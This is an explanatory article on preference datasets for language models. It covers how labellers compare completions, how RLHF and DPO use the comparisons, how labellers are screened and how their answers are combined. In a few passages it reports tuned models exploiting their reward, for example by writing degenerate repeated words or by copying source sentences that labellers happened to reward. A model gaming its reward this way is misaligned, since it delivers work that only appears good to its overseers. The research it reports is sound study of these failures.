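# Preference datasets for language models: how labellers choose between completions, how they are selected, and whose preferences the model learns

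## What is a preference dataset, and what is it used for?

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about text written by a language model. Each record holds a prompt (the question or instruction given to the model), two answers, and a label showing which answer somebody judged better. Developers use these records to adjust a model that already writes fluently, so that its answers become more like the ones people chose and less like the ones they rejected. Anthropic's early Claude models and Meta's Llama 2 went through several rounds of this tuning, according to Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

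A completion is the text a model produces in response to a prompt. A labeller is a person who judges completions, usually for pay; researchers also use the terms annotator, rater and crowdworker. Some developers use another AI model as the judge, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and machine judgements behind the latest systems. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two completions for the same prompt is better. The policy is the model that developers are tuning. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards.

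Tuning comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception held by half of all people. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

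A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not whether a poem is good or a reply is kind. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer. The approach also relies on judging being easier than writing. Most people can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either.

The following record is invented.

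| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I didn't get the job I interviewed for. What should I do now? |
| Completion A | I'm sorry, that's a disappointing result. Ask the interviewer for feedback while they still remember you, and send off another application this week. |
| Completion B | This is wonderful news in disguise! Something far better is on its way, so smile and enjoy your day. |
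| Criterion the labeller received | Choose the more positive completion. |
| Labeller's choice | B |

Completion B is now the "chosen" completion and A the "rejected" one. Positivity is the alignment criterion here, meaning the quality that the developers asked labellers to reward. The dataset may not record this criterion. The records that Rafailov and colleagues train on, for example, contain only a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected completion. Lambert stresses that the chosen completion is often merely better than the alternative shown, and that both completions in a pair may be wrong.

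### From records to a tuned model

There are two common ways to tune a model with these records. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a second model, trained on labellers' choices, to tune the first. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, labellers wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Labellers then compared completions, and the researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training raises the chosen completion's score relative to the rejected one's, until the scores predict labellers' choices as well as possible.

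In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy writes a completion for a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of completion more likely. No labeller takes part. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage, so the reward model's scores took the place of labellers' judgements on text that no labeller had read.

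A model trained only to maximise the score can learn to write nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from how the model behaved before tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) left out the penalty in one trial that used scores from an automatic sentiment classifier, and the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

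The same team found by accident that a reward model can closely reflect the instructions given to labellers. They had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful. A programming error then reversed the sign of the reward during a training run, while the researchers were asleep. By the end of the run, the policy wrote only sexually explicit text, even when given an innocent opening to continue.

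Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same records without a separate reward model. For each record, it raises the probability that the policy gives to the chosen completion relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. It makes larger adjustments for records that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round; Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate. The policy does not have to write new completions during training, so the procedure is simpler and needs less computation, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to ordinary supervised learning. In Rafailov and colleagues' own tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

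The choice between RLHF and DPO affects whose preferences a model learns less than one might expect. Both methods aim at the same objective through different mathematics, and neither can detect whether a labeller chose wisely or whether that choice reflects anyone else's preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what labellers' judgements are for, therefore applies nearly all of its analysis to both.

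The method was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. About an hour of these judgements taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a ready formula. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text. They used 5,000 comparisons to tune a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful style, and labellers preferred the result to the untuned model's text in 88 per cent of cases. InstructGPT (2022) used about 40 contractors and prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, for tasks such as brainstorming and summarising. Labellers preferred completions from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters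 to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Why developers ask for comparisons instead of scores

A mark out of ten can give more information than a choice between completions, because it also shows how good each one is. Ziegler and colleagues tried marks first, but they report that people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. In experiments on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful for training as marks.

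The researchers reported that when labellers rated completions from 1 to 10, two good labellers would often rank them in much the same order but use different parts of the scale. One person's 6 was another's 8, so the researchers had to convert the ratings before combining them. Ratings could also cluster on a few values, such as 7 and 8. This made quality control harder, because a careless labeller who entered 7 or 8 every time would look much like a conscientious one.

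Marks also drifted because labellers adjusted their standards as training changed the policy and the mix of completions they saw, so a 7 given late in the project did not mean the same as a 7 given at the start. Drift affects comparisons less because the labeller sees the completions together and can choose between them without a fixed standard.

This evidence is weaker than the wide use of comparisons might suggest. Ziegler and colleagues report their findings in a footnote and an appendix, and give no figures for how inconsistent the scores were. Christiano and colleagues say only that people found comparisons easier "in some domains". Ratings are also still used. The pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely copied dataset, were built from scores, and Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate overall quality from 1 to 7 when they evaluated their models.

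Comparisons also have drawbacks. A labeller who finds B slightly better than A leaves the same record as one who finds it much better. Anthropic's early interface let labellers express the strength of a preference on an eight-step scale, but according to Lambert, training used only which completion they preferred. The record also leaves out the labeller's reasons. One summary may be accurate but omit the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong, and the labeller has to decide which fault is worse. Ziegler and colleagues found such judgements difficult themselves. When they picked the best of four completions, two of the researchers agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

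### Three things that "preference" can mean

The "preferred" completion in a preference dataset may be one the labeller liked less. In the invented record above, the labeller might have found completion B glib and irritating, but picked it because the instructions asked for positivity. The person who had lost the job would quite possibly have wanted A. A choice can therefore stand for what the labeller likes, what they think the instructions call for, or what users or the wider public would want. These usually coincide on easy items, but where they differ, the record does not show which of them guided the choice.

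Instructions can get labellers to apply a common rule instead of their personal opinions, but the instructions need to be detailed. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Labellers asked for their personal feeling agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time. Those asked whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", with only a short definition, agreed 72.5 per cent of the time, and those given detailed written guidelines agreed 93.7 per cent of the time. The posts that divided the first group also tended to divide the second, and Röttger and colleagues concluded that people with brief instructions fall back on their own views. Results may differ somewhat for comparisons between completions,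 since the experiment used yes-or-no labels for tweets, but it gives a reason to doubt that a one-line criterion such as "choose the more helpful answer" yields anything other than personal opinion about helpfulness.

Labellers can follow instructions carefully and still miss what the developers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy in summaries but did not tell them to penalise copying. The tuned model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. They acknowledged that the quality labellers had judged did not match the one they had wanted the model to learn.

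The labelling task for InstructGPT combined all three meanings. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to work out what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, while following OpenAI's written instructions and using their own best judgement. They acknowledge that a labeller who sees only the prompt may misread the writer's intention. They describe the model as following the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers who instructed them, on prompts from a particular set of customers, and they decline to call the outcome "human values".

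Coyne considers the same ambiguity from the developer's side and asks why a labeller's judgement should count. Labellers may be extending the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide, supplying evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or exercising their own authority as a representative sample of the people whom the system will affect. Each role calls for a different kind of preference. Labellers who extend the developers' judgement should follow the instructions and suppress their personal tastes. Those who act as representatives should go by their own tastes instead, but these can represent the public's only if the group resembles the public.

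Coyne places both Ziegler and colleagues and InstructGPT under extension, but finds that InstructGPT's instructions left the labeller's role unclear. A labeller told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a private sense of those words. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why labellers so often disagree. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with how the group given the short definition behaved in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Two datasets can therefore both be described as recording helpfulness when one mainly holds labellers' readings of a company's rules and the other their own ideas of what help is.

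## How is a comparison between two completions collected?

To collect a comparison, the developer chooses a prompt, samples completions for it, shuffles their order, shows a labeller the instructions, records the labeller's choice, checks its quality and stores the result. Labellers decide only which completion is better, while the developer controls everything else, including which completions labellers compare and how much of their judgement reaches the model.

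Companies publish little about how they collect comparisons. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Two of the more detailed public sources are OpenAI's early papers and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Lambert describes HelpSteer as the largest recent release of human preference data.

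### Choosing the prompts

Labellers can express preferences only about subjects that the prompts raise. For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write the prompts, because customers seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3. Customers later supplied prompts by trying early InstructGPT models on a web page, where OpenAI warned them that it might train on their text. To keep the uses varied, the researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening and accepted at most 200 per user. They also filtered out personal information.

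About four in five of the 33,000 training prompts for comparisons came from customers, and more than 96 per cent of the whole dataset was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees. The researchers acknowledge that this biased the customer base towards their own networks.

For the more recent *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew on WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of chatbot conversations. They sampled the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, and removed potentially unsafe prompts and completions. The drawback of this removal is that labellers who never see a dangerous request cannot record whether a refusal is better than an answer.

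The developer must also decide whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the completions. The writer knows what they wanted, but they may favour a completion that flatters their opinions. Lambert lists this as an open question and credits the question to John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT.

### Sampling the completions

A language model chooses each word partly by chance, so one prompt can produce many different completions. Ziegler and colleagues sampled four completions per prompt from the same model. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took each pair of completions from two different models, out of a pool of 17 with between 2 billion and 340 billion parameters.

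When two completions are nearly alike, the label is close to random. Ziegler and colleagues point out that such pairs have no clear right answer, so even labellers who understand the task and try hard will disagree. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey of the method, add that labellers may spend a long time on one such pair. Lambert recalls that ChatGPT once showed him two replies with almost the same content and asked which he preferred.

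Very different completions are easy to judge, but a reward model learns little from them. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), researchers built artificial pairs by having a strong model write the bad answer, for example from a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and a weaker model write the good one. They found that the reward model could otherwise tell the two apart too easily. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes filtering out candidates that are too similar before labelling, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into another, closeness of meaning and length.

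Completions can also differ in wording while sharing the same values. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to care for an elderly parent. One completion answers in a friendly paragraph and the other in a numbered list, but both advise the user to put their career first. A labeller who believes that duty to parents comes first can't express that view by choosing between them, and her choice will be recorded as a preference about layout. Recruiting more labellers who share her view would not help, because they couldn't express it either. For this reason, the Community Alignment dataset uses deliberately varied candidate completions.

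### Order on the screen and instructions

Labellers may favour a completion because of its position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers preferred the second completion in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that the completion read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models happened to supply the second completion more often.

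The labellers had also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the second came out ahead by a similar margin, 39.3 to 33.9 per cent. This is consistent with the second responses being slightly better, but it is not conclusive, because labellers could see both responses when they scored them.

Ziegler and colleagues randomised the order of completions in their final evaluations. If a labeller tends to favour one position, random ordering spreads the resulting errors evenly, so that no model benefits from always appearing in that position, but it does not remove the labeller's bias.

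The labeller then reads the instructions. Ziegler and colleagues' instructions for judging positivity were only a few lines long, and labellers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had judged. The researchers note that the written instructions therefore did not completely define the task.

Instructions can also change during collection. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs as they found confusing passages and better understood what they wanted to measure. When labelling training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". If a user asked for something harmful, a labeller following the instructions could therefore choose the more obliging answer during training and reject it during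 evaluation.

More recent instructions can be specific to a type of task. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers who compared code checked whether it had enough comments and followed established style. Those working in languages other than English marked down completions in the wrong language. All of them could search the web, but Wang and colleagues prohibited the use of language models, whose judgements could otherwise have ended up in a dataset of human preferences.

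### Recording the choice

The answer format limits what a labeller can express.

| Format | What the labeller does | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of two | Picks A or B | Which one won, although the labeller may have been indifferent |
| Choice with ties | Picks A, B or "about the same" | Which one won, or that neither did |
| Graded choice | Picks a winner and says how much better it is | The winner and the claimed strength of the preference |
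| Best of four | Picks one completion | That the winner beat three others, but not how those three compare |
| Ranking of four | Puts all four in order | The result of all six possible pairs |

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four completions because reading the prompt takes time, and labellers could read it once to judge all four. In training, they raised the chosen completion's score relative to the scores of all four.

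HelpSteer2-Preference gives labellers seven options. They can rate either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or choose "Neither response is valid" when both are so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Wang and colleagues left out an option for equally good responses to discourage labellers from staying neutral and make them look harder for small differences. Labellers also write a short justification.

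InstructGPT's interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. Ties let labellers report that they see little difference, but the usual training method needs a winner and a loser. *Nemotron-Cascade* dropped every pair in HelpSteer3-Preference with an overall score of zero, which reduced about 40,000 pairs to 36,000. A forced choice keeps these pairs, but a labeller who sees no difference must guess, and the guess is recorded like any other preference.

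A grade of "slightly better" may not mean much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, gave participants five options, including "about the same". Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Consistency was low for responses they had first called slightly better, so the researchers tested models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. The sample is small, but it shows that one person's label can change within days.

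Different workforces may also use the same ratings differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers at Scale AI tended to call one response clearly "better", while those at another company, Translated, more often chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its workers, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. They also point out that Translated's labellers worked in different languages and possibly on easier prompts, so the responses they compared may have been closer in quality.

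There is some evidence that grades are still useful. In ordinary reward-model training, the quantity to reduce for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. With equal scores, the chosen completion has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88 per cent and the loss is smaller. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the labeller's grade, so a "much better" pair counted as if it appeared three times. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, rose from 91.5 to 92.7 per cent. The gain is modest, and the NVIDIA group has since criticised RewardBench for flaws that can favour some models.

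The written justifications did not help in the same experiments. A model that learned to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1 per cent, while one that learned only to name the winner scored 90.0 per cent. Justifications can still help people understand why a labeller chose as they did.

### Turning a ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine completions for each prompt. A ranking of K completions compares each one with every other, which gives K × (K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Four completions give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. With about 33,000 training prompts, Ouyang and colleagues could obtain between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties.

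The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine completions are much less informative than 36 separate judgements, because they all come from one person's reading of one prompt. If a labeller misreads the prompt and ranks the worst completion first, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

The overlap also made the reward model overfit. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model fitted the training examples too closely after a single pass and predicted new choices less well. In a ranking of nine, each completion belongs to eight pairs, so the model could adjust to the same text eight times.

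The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment. The reward model scored each completion once, and the training program used those scores to calculate the loss for every pair. It then averaged the losses so that a prompt with 36 pairs counted as much as one with six. This method took less computation, and the reward model was much better at predicting labellers' choices on prompts it had not seen in training.

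### Checking quality and combining answers

For Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale AI checked its freelance workers with hidden test questions. A few trusted labellers first judged a large number of items, and the company kept those on which several of them agreed. It mixed these with the real work, removed freelancers who did badly on them, and discarded those freelancers' answers. The project therefore needed more labelling than the final dataset contains. Developers also use similar tests to decide who may become a labeller.

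Other checks screen for carelessness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because participants had left a pair unfinished, failed an attention check or otherwise behaved abnormally.

When several people judge a pair, the developer can also compare their answers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave most pairs to three to five labellers. They kept the three closest scores and rounded their average, but rejected the pair if those three scores were more than two points apart. In the examples below, negative scores favour response 1 and positive scores favour response 2. The two examples that end in exclusion come from the researchers, and the others are invented.

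| Labellers' scores | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Average 2.3, rounded to 2: response 2 is better |
| −2, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Average 1.3, rounded to 1: response 2 is slightly better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Average −0.3, rounded to 0: excluded from training |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Four points apart: excluded |

If the scores are −2, 1, 1 and 2, one labeller clearly preferred response 1, but the −2 has no effect on the overall score. The procedure handles a careless answer and a considered minority view the same way.

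Filtering raised the measured agreement between labellers from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.878 for the final dataset. These figures are weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but the filtering itself produces some of the increase. If five labellers tossed coins to decide which response was slightly better, at least three would always give the same answer, and the pair would enter the dataset as an agreed preference. The raw figure is therefore a better guide to how far the labellers agreed.

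Where two responses had the same helpfulness score, labellers showed an overall preference for one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. This finding supports forced choices, since comparing responses probably brings out differences that a five-point score misses. But the same caution applies, because the filter may have produced some of these preferences.

Developers can also check a finished dataset with a separate reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one to score both completions in each pair and looked for pairs in which the rejected completion scored higher. In UltraFeedback, the reward model's scores often disagreed with the original ratings, which came from GPT-4. Such a check can find mistakes, but the reward model was itself trained on somebody's preferences, so a pair it flags may only reflect a preference that was rare in its training data.

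### One labeller or several

For the same money, a developer can have one person judge each of 30,000 pairs or three people judge each of 10,000. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, "for cost reasons". They acknowledge that repeated labelling could have shown where contractors disagreed, and so where one model was unlikely to suit them all. They also suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the preferences of labellers from that group might deserve more weight. With only one label per pair, a developer cannot tell whether those labellers would have chosen differently.

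In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues rejected 10 per cent of pairs because the labellers' scores were too far apart, and the scores for 22 per cent of the remainder averaged zero. With one labeller per pair, almost all of these pairs, about three in ten overall, would have entered the dataset with a winner and a loser.

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5 per cent of their questions to five labellers each, which cost less than sending every question to several labellers. This shows how often labellers disagree overall, but not which of the other questions they would have disagreed about.

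What the developer stores matters as much as how many people answer. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, keeps four labels for each pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. It also records how strongly each person felt, how long they took, and how they judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. Researchers can later combine these labels in different ways. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair, to imitate typical RLHF data, and then tested it against the majority's choice. The majority's choice can't be recovered from a dataset that kept only one label per pair.

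### Collecting before, during or between rounds of tuning

In offline collection, labellers compare completions from the original model and finish before tuning begins. But tuning changes what the model writes. Suppose labellers have compared only clumsy summaries, and the tuned model starts to write polished ones with invented details. The reward model was not trained on any comparisons of such text, so its scores may be badly wrong.

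Developers therefore prefer "on-policy" data, meaning comparisons between completions from the model they are tuning, or at least from closely related models. Lambert considers this particularly important for RLHF, although he says the need for it is not well documented. Public datasets are less useful for this reason. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, contains completions from models that were popular in August 2024, so a developer who uses it to tune a different model today may be correcting habits that model doesn't have.

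In online collection, labellers compare completions while the policy is being tuned, so the comparisons keep up with the policy. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with labellers and paused tuning whenever the answers fell behind schedule. They retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Three quarters of the additional labels were due by the halfway point.

Online collection made almost no difference for continuing stories in a positive or descriptive style, but it seemed to matter more for summaries. Labellers preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's about 65 per cent of the time, for both news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers warn that results varied considerably between training runs and that repeating runs with human labellers was expensive, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

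Online collection also made quality control harder. By the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model. The researchers often didn't notice a fall in quality until a run had finished, sometimes well after. The hidden test questions contained completions from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as tuning changed the policy and the real tasks began to look different. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame online collection for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

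Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead of continuously during training. Labellers compare completions from the original model, and the developer checks the answers and trains a reward model on them. The developer then tunes the policy while keeping the reward model fixed, collects new comparisons from the tuned policy and repeats. Labels can take longer to arrive, which leaves time to find bad ones before they affect training. Engineers can also test each part of the system separately. Ziegler and colleagues offered this as a plan and had not yet compared it with the alternatives. Their offline experiments do not settle the question, because they had required the same fast turnaround for those labels.

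According to Lambert, a typical commercial contract delivers a batch of comparisons every week for about six weeks. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches, while they and the labelling company are still refining the task, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Because labelling companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, a team whose tuning goes badly may have to keep paying for comparisons between completions from a model it no longer trusts.

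### A collection protocol from 2026

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons of long research reports written by AI systems that search the web and combine what they find. They began with a network of facts from web pages. A language model turned chains of these facts into questions, which GPT-5 reworded to sound more like those of real users.

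Two AI models then wrote several reports for each question under different settings. Human reviewers and another language model removed reports with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow reasoning, and kept the best two. The researchers made the comparison difficult on purpose to capture fine distinctions. As a result, the final labels contain little information about how people weigh a serious factual error against, say, better organisation.

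Lv and colleagues had sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare pairs of reports. The experts chose the report they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. At least three experts judged each pair independently, and the majority decided the winner. The final record holds only the question, the preferred report and the other report, so a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. The dataset covers more than 5,000 questions, so each expert made over 900 judgements on average, and one person with unusual tastes can affect hundreds of pairs. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues divided a larger job among over 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions.

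The researchers used these records to train a model that writes a marking scheme for each question. They rewarded the model when its scheme gave the experts' preferred report the higher mark, and penalised it otherwise. They then used the marking schemes to train systems that write reports, which extended the 16 experts' preferences to questions the experts had never seen.

AI models can also influence the labeller's choice directly. Labellers for Seed1.5-VL saw the latest reward models' ranking of the completions as initial guidance. This saves time, but a labeller who accepts the suggested order may pass on the preferences of the people who trained those reward models.

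## How do criteria such as positivity or low toxicity decide who labels?

Labellers apply a criterion such as positivity or low toxicity when they choose between completions, but the developer often uses it first to decide who can be a labeller. The developer writes the criterion into an instruction, has people it trusts answer some sample items, and compares everyone else's answers with theirs. Those who match often enough join or stay in the pool of labellers whose judgements enter the dataset.

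The developer chooses the wording of the instruction, which narrows the criterion; the trusted people, whose labels count as correct; and the pass mark, which sets how much disagreement is acceptable. Another developer could reasonably make each choice differently. A developer looking for people who can tell whether a text is positive can therefore end up selecting people who judge positivity much as the trusted labellers do.

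### Positivity

In their experiment with cheerful stories, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation. Labellers had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood that the events and descriptions implied. The rule against sexually explicit or "otherwise offensive" content applied even when the tone was cheerful.

This rule makes inoffensiveness part of the test for positivity. A bawdy, good-humoured scene is positive in the ordinary sense, but under these instructions labellers should choose a dull one over it. The instructions do not define "offensive" either, so labellers had to work out from the researchers' example comparisons, or from their own sense of decency, whether swearing or a joke about religion counted.

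Suppose a labeller must choose between two continuations of a story about two friends leaving a funeral. In one, they go to a bar, swear affectionately at each other and laugh until they cry. In the other, they walk home in silence, and one remarks that the rain has stopped. A labeller who hears affection in the swearing picks the bar, while one who finds swearing offensive has to reject it. If this pair is used to test labellers, the one who disagrees with the reference answer is less likely to keep the job.

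The researchers ran a parallel experiment on vividly descriptive writing. They told labellers to count only physical details and ignore abstract facts, but gave no rule about offensive content. A freelancer who chose an explicit but richly detailed scene could therefore be right on the descriptive task and wrong on the other.

Scale AI continually tested freelancers on these instructions with hidden questions, which they had to pass to stay. It drew the questions from items on which several trusted labellers agreed. The company kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, which affected how often they received a test question. It also occasionally checked quality against a small number of the researchers' own answers.

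Testing labellers only on items where trusted labellers agreed makes the test less likely to exclude capable people. Two of the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time, so if the test had covered every item, with one researcher's choices as the reference answers and a pass mark of 75 per cent, the other would probably have failed.

But the agreement came from a small group of labellers whom Scale had chosen and trained. If all of them read "offensive" strictly, the strict reading becomes the correct answer, and a freelancer with a looser reading loses marks on items that everyone who made the test thought uncontroversial. The test left out items on which the trusted labellers disagreed, so the freelancers who remained may have been alike in easy cases but still quite different in hard ones.

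The effort of finding good labellers also encourages developers to keep the same people. Ziegler and colleagues report that in a short project, this effort can easily exceed that of the labelling needed for training. They point out that developers can spread it over several tasks by identifying consistently good workers. A freelancer who matched the trusted labellers on positivity might then go on to judge summaries, although recognising positive text has little to do with judging whether a summary is accurate.

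### From low toxicity to "sensitive" speech

InstructGPT's prompts covered a much wider range of subjects, some of them controversial. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text.

The researchers first asked labellers whether a completion was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the completion denigrated a protected class, contained sexual or violent content, or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

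To recruit labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI tested whether applicants could recognise "sensitive" speech, defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, whether because it was toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental, political or something else. This is much broader than toxicity. A calm summary of a party's immigration policy isn't toxic, but it is political and could upset some readers, so an applicant who was good at spotting insults might still lose marks for not flagging it.

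The selection had four parts.

| What applicants did | How the researchers used it | Approximate cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive speech in prompts and completions | Measured agreement with their own labels | 75 per cent |
| Ranked several completions for the same prompt by overall quality | Measured agreement with their own labels | 75 per cent |
| Wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Rated each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average | 6 |
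| Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | Tried to build a team that covered many areas | None |

The researchers describe these cut-offs as "soft". They looked for people who did well on all four parts, but because the last part was subjective, they made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised records. An applicant with 74 per cent could presumably have been chosen over one with 76 per cent.

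The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content about many groups of people. They explain that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they used a self-assessment that asked applicants what they felt able to judge.

Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. The answers measure confidence. Somebody who grew up in a religious minority may know how much its members disagree and hesitate to speak for them, while a confident outsider may claim to be comfortable. The researchers do not report checking whether applicants were good at judging speech about the groups they named.

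The test for the whole team also conflicts with the aim of including many perspectives. Suppose an applicant flags a phrase because people in her community find it insulting, but the researchers did not flag it because they didn't know this. Her answer counts as an error in the agreement score, even though the self-assessment was meant to find this kind of knowledge.

The researchers continued to influence the labellers after recruiting them. They trained new labellers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about unclear cases in a shared chat room, where the rest of the team could learn how OpenAI wanted them to judge similar cases. They kept the team small so they could communicate closely with its members.

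### Who passed

Ouyang and colleagues sent their labellers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About three quarters were under 35. Half identified as male and 44 per cent as female. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and more than a third had a master's. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent, and Americans 17 per cent. Seven other nationalities, including Albanian, Colombian and Zimbabwean, had one person each (5 per cent).

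The researchers describe the labellers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but only 39 per cent were American or Filipino, and Filipino was the only Southeast Asian nationality listed. The description is probably based on the ethnicity question, to which 53 per cent answered "Southeast Asian". The published categories do not include "South Asian", so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents may have chosen "Southeast Asian" as the closest option.

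Fewer than half the team answered the survey, and those who did may differ from those who did not. The published results leave out politics, religion and income, and there is no matching survey of the applicants who failed the screening. The results therefore cannot show whether the screening favoured people with particular views.

In a second set of questions, the researchers asked the labellers what they thought of the work. All 19 agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is surprising, because Coyne found that the same instructions left the labeller's role unclear. One possible explanation is that the researchers had selected people who already interpreted such cases as the researchers did. These labellers would have filled the gaps in the instructions as the writers intended, so the instructions would have seemed clear to them.

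### How a pass mark changes a mixed group of applicants

Ouyang and colleagues do not report the number of applicants or the length of their tests, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much the screening changed the pool of labellers. An invented example shows how much an ordinary-looking pass mark can change a pool.

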